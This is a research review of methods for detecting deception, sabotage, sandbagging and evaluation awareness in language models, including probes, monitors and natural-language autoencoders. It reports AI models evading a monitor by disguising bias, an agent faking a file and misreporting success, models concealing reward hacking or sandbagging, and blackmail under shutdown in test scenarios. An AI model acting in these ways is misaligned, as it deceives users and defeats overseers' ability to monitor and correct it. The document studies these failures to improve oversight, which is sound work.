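Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. A model that makes a mistake or invents a fact is not doing this. They adapt a scale from research on animals:

- Passive deception doesn't respond to anything. A stick insect looks like a twig whatever happens around it.
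- Conditioned deception is a reaction to a cue. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably just reacting to the name.
- Complex deception depends on what the other party will believe. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold, and would play differently against someone who seemed likely to call.

Smith and colleagues concentrate on strategic deception, the complex kind, because ordinary testing can deal with much of the rest. For instance, developers can measure how much a chatbot flatters its users and train it to stop. But a strategically deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over.

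Distinguishing conditioned deception from complex deception requires experiments. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want to mislead its owner (complex deception), or it may just have learned that whining opens the door (conditioned deception). If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the second explanation seems more likely.

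The same doubt arises in a case where other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded bias against applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe those applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been concealing the bias deliberately or have learned a reflex to write harshly about some people, and the summaries would be the same either way. Whether they should be labelled deceptive depends on what the model would have done in other circumstances, which is what people want the detector to help them predict.

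### Why clear examples are scarce

Chat assistants rarely deceive without encouragement, so researchers usually test them in invented situations. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent who knows about a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, and narrated its own rigid posture and professional calm. MASK counts this answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to fool the reader.

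They also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt probably had. It very often named an AI safety or machine learning researcher for MASK prompts, but seldom for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the model suspicious, so its answers don't show what it represented while it was playing the agent.

Deception is also hard to identify because a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and call the model deceptive if it contradicts that belief in another. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so unless they gave it strong evidence against this or used prompts that were close to jailbreaks. But under the MASK prompts, a simple request to stop roleplaying nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. If the prompt from Smith and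 colleagues changed what Gemini believed about itself, then it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen.

A model may also say something false because it is trying to follow instructions. Prompts in an early version of one dataset stated that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and required a single letter as the reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. The dataset's rule labels a wrong answer as deceptive if the model answers correctly without the threat. By that rule, Claude 3.5 Haiku's errors under harm pressure would also count as deception. But Anthropic traced those errors to interference with the heads that select the answer, which need not involve an intention to mislead.

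### Ways around the shortage

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but insufficient. One is to detect any statement the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to mislead. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a model that deceives strategically would probably have to make some when questioned. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes and decide whether a statement made while playing a character counts as a falsehood.

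Researchers could instead take their labels from the chain of thought. This works fairly well for current models, which tend to write out any complicated plan. But every example labeled deceptive will then contain explicit talk of deceiving, and a detector could score well by responding to that talk. Any deception that the chain of thought doesn't mention would also be labeled honest.

A third option is to train a model organism with a known hidden behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does and may produce only a reflex. Researchers can also train a model on invented documents to give it a known false belief, but this sometimes fails, and checking whether it worked requires the same methods as checking any other belief. Training the model to hide the belief well makes this check harder.

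Agents in realistic settings offer better evidence of deception in one respect, because their actions can contradict their words and so give a clue to what they believe. Two incompatible statements from a chatbot give no such clue. But realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations for apparent deception, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.

Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might also work on complex ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that nobody could demonstrate it, and a company would want a demonstration before pausing a deployment because of a detector's alarm.

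Even perfect labels would not guarantee a working detector, because a detector that reads activations can work only if deceptive cases have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. Through this search alone, it may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, without any component that represents them. Deception could likewise be a regular pattern in a model's behaviour without a common internal cause.

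These arguments are strongest against claims to have detected strategic deception and much weaker against detectors with a more modest target. Smith and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead specify an observable misbehaviour in current models and try to detect it.

### Probes for lies and sabotage

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe that much of the later work builds on. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Researchers make the model produce the same factual statement twice, such as one about the size of the blue whale, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement doesn't change, any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. The researchers then train the probe, a simple classifier,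 to tell the two sets of activations apart.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on statements about topics such as whales, then tested it on quite different material, including cases where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on safety evaluations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999, which is impressive given that training. The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

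Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and ten sets of deceptive and honest responses. With the original instructions, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 but varied widely across the sets. It scored 0.984 on a set in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, which is barely better than guessing. It scored 0.374 on one part of MASK, so it tended to rank honest answers there as more deceptive than the lies.

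They then wrote 57 new pairs of instructions. Some targeted one of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or exaggeration, while others varied the general wording or served as controls. The pair that did best on a separate validation set raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each set of responses raised it to 0.797, which the researchers present as a ceiling. This figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing the scores, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. In their tests on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the original probe when the type of deception was known in advance.

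The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. What a "deception probe" detects therefore depends heavily on how its makers expressed their idea of deception in two sentences of instructions. Probes trained and tested on responses from the same set did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So something in the activations separates lies from honest answers in each set, but it may differ from set to set, and it may be an artifact of how the set was built.

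*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests how a probe can score below chance. If the model answers honestly in all the training examples, the true answer and the answer that the context calls for are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe tracks. In a deceptive context the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC as a detector of one is 1 minus its AUROC as a detector of the other. An AUROC of 0.374 becomes 0.626 if the researcher inverts the probe's scores, but a user would have to know beforehand whether to invert them.

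The same paper cites an experiment in which Taufeeque and colleagues put four models through further reinforcement learning without training against the probe. The probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar subjects still fell to 0.376, so a probe that worked before an update may need testing again afterward. A successful probe also does not give researchers a way to control deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception did not go along with success at steering it.

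Probes have done better at detecting sabotage by AI agents, where researchers have trained them on far more data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes with other monitors on nine models, using up to 152,980 training examples. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a separate AI monitor, the agent monitoring itself or the agent's own report. On the largest Qwen model, the probe's lead over the separate monitor was 25 to 28 percentage points. The methods were closer when judged by AUROC on one test of sabotage, where the probes led for only two of the three largest models, so comparing AUROCs alone would miss much of the probes' practical advantage.

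### From AUROC to alarms

AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose a modest target, observable misbehaviour. They had nine models carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, under pressures such as an order from a supposed authority or a file that wouldn't open. One agent had to forward a return label but found that the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the same name and told the user that it had sent the printable label.

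A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. A report counted as deceptive if it materially misled the user, whatever the agent intended. The share of deceptive reports ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This definition avoids most of the labelling problems, but it does not test for strategic deception.

The researchers then tested probes on transcripts from Gemini models. They had no access to Gemini's activations, so they replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained the probes on that model's activations. These probes detect how one model processes another model's transcript. GLM's activations may reflect a contradiction that a careful human reader would also notice, such as one between a report of success and an earlier error message, whether or not anything inside Gemini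 marked the report as false. The experiment supports using probes this way to monitor transcripts, but it is not evidence for or against an internal sign of deception in the model that wrote them.

The probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 2%, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is deceptive in real use. Then 100,000 runs include 100 deceptive ones and 99,900 honest ones:

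| False positive rate | Deceptive runs caught | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

At the 2% setting, about one alarm in 36 is real. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it removes true alarms faster than false ones.

The table treats the paper's false positive rate as a rate per run, but Zhang and colleagues set it per turn, and their runs averaged 16 turns. An honest run has several chances to set off an alarm. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. The AUROC shows that it can't have been that high here, assuming that it compares whole runs. At the 2% setting the probe missed 16 of the 37 deceptive runs. Every honest run that set off an alarm must have outscored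 all 16 of those. An AUROC of 0.979 means that only 2.1% of all pairs were in the wrong order, so the share x of honest runs with an alarm must satisfy

(16/37) × x ≤ 0.021, and therefore x ≤ 0.049

With a false-alarm rate near 5%, there would be almost 5,000 false alarms alongside the 57 true ones. The detection rate of 56.8% is also uncertain, because with so few deceptive runs it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

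False alarms matter less when misbehaviour is common. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found that agents often satisfied a task's scoring rule without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by copying a remembered solution. This happened in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. If half of all runs involve cheating, a detector with AgentDecept's 56.8% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate would produce 28,400 true alarms and 1,000 false ones per 100,000 runs.

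Goodfire compared activations on simple synthetic code examples and found a direction that accompanies this cheating. The direction also responds strongly to ordinary web text about gaming a measure, such as a passage on computers designed to do well in speed tests but not in general use, so it is less likely to track an incidental feature of the code examples. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed and generalised well beyond their training data. The title's claim that models "know" what they are doing goes further than that evidence, since a signal can accompany cheating without being a judgement about it. The distinction hardly matters for the uses Goodfire has in mind, such as pausing a training run or finding tasks that reward cheating.

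### Reading a suspicion that the model does not state

Sometimes an internal sign that a model recognises a safety test is more useful than a sign of deception. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, in which case its good conduct in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they can easily notice it only when the model mentions it.

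*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can reveal awareness that a model does not express. The tool uses two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the theory that if the activation can be rebuilt from the text, the text must describe something in it.

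In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model did not blackmail the engineer or mention a test, but a text from the autoencoder read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined 16 evaluations, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the autoencoder's text for any of those tokens clearly referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never expressed suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for a well-known coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

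Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected when they steered the model or rewrote the prompts. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure in all six evaluations where they tried this, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. Together with the low rate in real conversations, these results are good evidence that the measure responds to something like suspicion.

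The autoencoder can't measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder indicated this awareness less often than the model said outright that it was being tested, because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed that statement. Awareness alone also doesn't show that the model would have acted differently in real use. To establish that, researchers would have to suppress the awareness and see whether the behaviour changed.

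The texts also get details wrong, often describing things that aren't in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in themes that recur over several tokens, and check important findings by other means. In one test, they rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's texts referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. An attribution graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied mainly on that result. The researchers conclude that the model was registering a mismatch, not planning to deceive. A monitor might reasonably have raised an alarm, but only as the misreport happened, because nothing earlier in the texts supported a forecast.

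The autoencoders also helped in an audit. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the automated scoring used during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% with other tools. The auditor started with the information that there was something to find, so the result doesn't show how often it would report a hidden motive in a model that has none.

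### An audit with innocent models in it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models as well as models that sandbagged. Sandbagging means hiding a capability, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test for dangerous skills. One team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign, and gave some of them harmless but distracting habits. A second team had to work out which ones were sandbagging.

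In the first phase, the second team could read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes based on the Goldowsky-Dill method. It classified only one model correctly. It estimated a more than 90% chance that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, and it declared only Cedar fit for release, although Cedar sandbagged in nearly every test.

The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar. Its deception scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's, and Taylor and colleagues consider probes arguably the best method of that phase. But the team had good reasons not to rely on them. The distracting habits also raised the scores of a benign model. Another benign model looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. The second sandbagger's deception score was no higher when it was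 sandbagging than when it wasn't. In one game, Cedar's deception scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered.

After the game, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging, along with features from sparse autoencoders. The new probes did about as well as the old ones. The features looked promising, but the researchers couldn't say whether a team that didn't already know which models were sandbagging would have avoided falsely accusing the others.

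In the second phase, the team could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration brought out Cedar's hidden ability, and the team got two of five classifications right. Later analysis showed that this training would also have worked on the other sandbagger, but it sometimes improved benign models too. Removing sandbagging was therefore easier than proving it had been there, and developers can remove it without knowing whether it was present.

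The audit was a hard test because the first team set out to fool the second. Models that learn to sandbag without a team's help might be easier to catch. The audit also involved only one team of investigators, so its results can't be used to estimate general error rates.

### An alarm and a silence

A positive finding gives investigators at least one case to check. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the autoencoder's texts suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Once they had those examples, they no longer had to rely on the autoencoder, which sometimes makes things up. Even the detector in the base-rate table would reduce 100,000 runs to about 2,055, of which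 57 would be deceptive, and that is few enough for investigators to read more closely.

A negative finding leaves nothing to check. In the same example, the detector raises no alarm on 43 deceptive runs and 97,902 honest ones. A run without an alarm still has about a 1 in 2,280 chance of being deceptive, a little less than half the 1 in 1,000 chance for runs overall.

Checking more runs may not make up for a detector's misses, because the misses probably aren't independent. If they were, a detector with a 57% chance of catching deception in each run would have about a 0.02% chance (0.43^10) of missing it in all ten runs where a model deceived. But Natarajan and colleagues' original probe did little better than chance on deliberate underperformance, and a probe that doesn't respond to one kind of deception may miss every instance of it. The choice of layer can have a similar effect. In the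 audit of the Haiku model, autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced texts about exploiting the scoring, while those trained on a later layer did not.

To certify that a model is honest, an auditor would need to know how sensitive the detector is to every kind of deception the model might engage in. Measuring that requires labelled examples of each kind, which Smith and colleagues say are missing. However sensitive the detector was, it would miss a mechanism that stayed inactive throughout the audit.

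### Nanda's argument and the replies

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that interpretability has deep flaws, as behavioural tests do. Even when a model isn't hiding anything, interpretability tools introduce errors and leave much of the network unexplained. Proving the absence of deception seems extremely hard to him, since researchers could always have missed the part that matters. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies models' internal processes, used to accept the common argument that safety has to rest on looking inside the model, because a sufficiently capable deceiver could fake everything it says but could not as easily fake its internal processes. He now thinks this argument holds the two approaches to different standards.

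Nanda would still use interpretability as one layer of defence, alongside methods such as monitoring the chain of thought. He expects it to make safeguards better but not highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He is less confident about what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

Several readers of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* disagreed with parts of this. One proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. A second reader agreed in principle, but knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain. A separate reply contained a warning that a part researchers seemed to understand might carry information nobody had noticed.

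Another reader thought that developers don't need to find every deceptive mechanism, only to know whether deception is high and rising from one model to the next, or low and falling. This is a much easier question, but answering it requires a detector whose sensitivity stays roughly constant between models. Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment suggests that further training can disrupt a probe even when the model isn't trained against it.

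The best argument for examining a model's internals came from a reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, who imagined a safe model and a dangerous one with identical results on every test. Any method that could tell them apart would have to use something other than test results. This is right, and it explains why behavioural testing alone may not be enough, but it doesn't show that the available internal methods can tell the two models apart.

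A commenter also replied that the Goldowsky-Dill probe was already "95-99% accurate" as a detector, probably referring to its AUROC. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself "a big convert" to probes because they are simple and they work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards tasks on which they can measure whether a method helps. His example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

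## When has knowledge of a mechanism predicted behaviour?

Knowing a mechanism sometimes helps researchers predict what a model will do on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence so far in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used mechanisms found by earlier researchers to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly when familiar tasks came in unfamiliar forms.

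### Predicting which answers are wrong

They used five tasks. One was the name-completion task, and another was PriceTag, in which the model judges whether an item's price lies between two limits. RAVEL tests factual recall, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and UnlearnHP is an instruction-following task from research on unlearning. Earlier work had explained how models do the name task and PriceTag, but only parts of how they do the other three.

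For each task, Huang and colleagues wrote two sets of altered prompts that kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. Changing the currency format in PriceTag lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, and rewording the templates in the name task lowered it from 98% to 71%.

Both methods rely on a causal variable, an intermediate result that the model must compute to reach its answer. In the name task, one such variable is whether the correct name comes first or second. To locate it, the researchers looked for a part of the residual stream where swapping values between two prompts changes the answer in the way the algorithm implies.

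Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has computed the variable properly on a new prompt. The researcher copies the activations that should contain it and pastes them into k other prompts that the model answers correctly. If the correct name comes first in the new prompt, each of the k prompts should now produce its own first name. In its simplest form, the score is

score = (number of the k prompts that give the implied answer) / k

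If k is 10 and nine of the ten prompts give the implied answer, the score is 0.9 and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. If only four do, the score is 0.4 and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Value probing takes less compute. The researcher trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the model's activations on prompts it got right. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A score of 0.99 means that the activations clearly match one value, while 0.55 means that they lie near the boundary and the model's answer may be wrong.

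Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that do not use the mechanism. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own output. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to separate right answers from wrong ones. For each task, the table shows the AUROC on familiar inputs and then on one altered set. For confidence, it shows whichever version did best in each condition.

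| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Choosing the right name, names in another language | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL, new worked examples in the prompt | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
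| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded template | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks, so those results gave little reason to prefer the causal methods. But the probe's scores fell sharply on several of the ten altered sets. Counterfactual simulation held up much better and did best on eight of the ten, with an average AUROC across the altered sets 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

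Part of the advantage came from choosing which activations to probe. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of correctness probe on different parts of the activations. Across the ten altered sets, AUROC averaged 0.78 for probes on the causal variables, 0.71 for probes at the last token and 0.68 for probes on activations outside the causal variables. But on MMLU and UnlearnHP, probing the causal variables was no better than probing the last token. On the reworded name task, the probe on the causal variable scored 0.665, below the 0.749 for the probe on activations outside it.

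A strong causal effect did not guarantee a good prediction. In some early layers, swapping the variable reliably changed the answer, but the same activations predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early results easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The results also bear on Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant pathways. A dormant pathway would be unlikely to help predict which unfamiliar prompts the model gets wrong, so predicting them successfully is some evidence that the model uses the variables.

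### What the prediction covers

The methods predict whether an answer is correct, not what the answer will be. In counterfactual simulation, the researcher runs the model on the new prompt and then judges the result, so it is not a forecast in the usual sense. Value probing can sometimes predict correctness from the prompt alone, but it was the less reliable of the two.

Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is easier than predicting what it will answer, because it requires knowing only the mechanism that produces correct answers. Huang and colleagues' approach can therefore work even if a circuit reproduces the model's errors poorly, as Zhang and colleagues found for the name task. If the usual mechanism hasn't run properly, the answer is probably wrong, and one can predict this without knowing what produced the answer.

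The researchers also needed to start with an algorithm for the task, pairs of prompts for locating its variables, and a set of prompts that the model was known to answer correctly. They had to know that their alterations left the task unchanged. Their knowledge could be incomplete. For MMLU, they relied only on the multiple-choice format that all the questions share, without knowing how the model answers law or algebra questions. On familiar MMLU questions, however, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence.

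### Consistent circuits and consistent performance

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) predicted which versions of a task a model would handle well, reasoning that a model that has learned a general method should use the same circuit on every version.

Sun avoids having to decide which edges belong to the circuit. Every edge e instead gets a number for each version of the task:

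c(e) = average of (score without e − score of the intact model)

Two versions count as similar if they rank the edges in a similar order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose that a model has four edges, ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 in importance on one version and 2, 1, 3, 4 on another. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is

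1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between versions stays above a chosen threshold, however the researcher has divided the task. (If there are several ways of dividing it, the lowest average counts.)

In the main case study, Sun gave Gemma-2-2b addition problems in which each number had between one and eight digits. That makes 64 versions, each with more than 79,000 model edges to rank. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the versions fell into roughly five groups. For example, sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number.

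This suggested that the model had not learned that a + b equals b + a, so Sun expected its accuracy to depend on the order of the numbers. On 1,000 problems of each version, the model did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. Accuracy also dropped steeply between some neighbouring versions in different groups, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one, but declined smoothly within a group.

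Sun reports that stability also predicted generalisation in two other case studies, one on evaluating Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) and one on sports understanding, which has no obvious algorithm. Asking the model to reason step by step could make its circuits more stable.

The addition result predicts behaviour from internal evidence, but fairly coarsely. The groups indicate where accuracy may change, not how high it will be, and a model that always failed to carry the one could still have a stable circuit. The correlation also covers every edge, including thousands that barely matter, so changes in the order of unimportant edges could make two versions look different. Rai and colleagues found that the overlap between two circuits' edges was a poor predictor of whether one could perform the other's function. Sun describes the link between instability and failure as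 a correlation that may indicate a cause.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

In a note published in May 2026, Anthropic investigated which features change a model's answer when researchers steer with them. Features that look alike can have different effects. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two features that both seem to be about green become active. Suppressing one of them changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other leaves it unchanged.

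The two features influence different later features. The one that had no effect feeds into features for writing colours as codes, as web designers do. The other feeds into features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers used these connections to choose a question for which the first feature should matter, and asked for the code for green. This time, suppressing that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

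To test this more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which could change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to have an effect, and scored the position of the right one:

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5.

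| What Opus 4.7 could see about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text, and the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| That text, and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, 0.457 corresponds to an average position of 2.4 and 0.355 to an average position of 2.1, while guessing would give 2.5. The connections helped, but the right feature still ranked only about second on average. Anthropic calls the improvement modest and the work preliminary.

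The same note reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Anthropic examined several features related to desperation, only one of which had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail the engineer, and strengthening the others did not. The connections correctly predicted the model's behaviour under steering, but the experiment doesn't test whether an ordinary prompt would ever activate the feature that strongly.

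### Do these conditions hold outside narrow tasks?

These successes came under favourable conditions. The tasks were narrow, and each prediction was easy to check because there was a right answer or a clear change in the output. The researchers also knew what to look for inside the model, whether that was a variable, a difference between circuits or a connection to a later feature. They then tested their expectations on something new, such as an altered prompt.

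Ordinary conversation meets few of these conditions. Huang and colleagues chose tasks in which a few input variables completely determine the correct output, but no such variables determine the correct reply to someone who asks for advice about a divorce. Refusal comes closer to meeting the conditions, because harmfulness is an obvious candidate for the causal variable. But a model can recognise harm without refusing, and in reasoning models the outcome can also depend on the chain of thought. For strategic deception, researchers have neither an agreed variable nor enough clear examples to test a prediction.

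Limited prediction may be possible for tasks with a regular structure. Huang and colleagues give the example of medical records in which a model inserts references to source data instead of writing out the facts. Researchers could treat those references as variables and estimate which parts of a record are wrong. These estimates would be useful, but they would help little in predicting what the same model does in a free conversation.

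### Would a fuller understanding be enough?

Researchers disagree about whether a more complete account of a model's mechanisms would make prediction possible in general. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the whole approach is probably mistaken, because language models are complex systems whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect tracking every neuron to work better.

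Another argument is based on compression. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, the model could presumably be far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. A DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the components it found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. A neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear role on one dataset responded to quite different sentences on another. They describe the returns from a decade of such work as "roughly nonexistent".

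The compression argument is a good one against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one task, which is all Huang and colleagues needed. Their results also show that "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. The AI Frontiers essay recommends working from the top down, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons. But the refusal direction is such a pattern, so studying larger units does not remove the problem of new inputs.

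Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, takes nearly the opposite view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped produce some of the early evidence that networks are tangled, but argued in October 2026 that the field, himself included, had misread it. On the usual account, a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones, which is called superposition, and researchers need tools such as sparse autoencoders to untangle them.

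In a famous example from the image model InceptionV1, a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons, as we would expect if the network were storing it there. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained it with a better architecture, keeping the size and training data the same.

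A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main role and about 7% have two related roles. Many of the apparent exceptions seem to have developed from a single role. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, and he calls his essay a working hypothesis.

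If he is right, researchers could trace circuits through a model's own neurons, without the errors that a substitute network introduces. That would remove one serious obstacle to prediction, but others would remain. A model's behaviour depends on how its parts combine, and researchers can't work that out just from knowing what each part does.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, presses a related point. Goodfire had also reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and that written explanations of neurons could predict when they would be active. The reply praises this work but asks which texts it used. It proposes trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests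 a simple test, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. That is a sensible minimum, and a figure for how many neurons are interpretable can't show whether an explanation meets it.

### Two laboratories change course

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the change at Google DeepMind. For each safety problem, the team now looks for a measurable task that can stand in for it, and tries simple methods before complicated ones.

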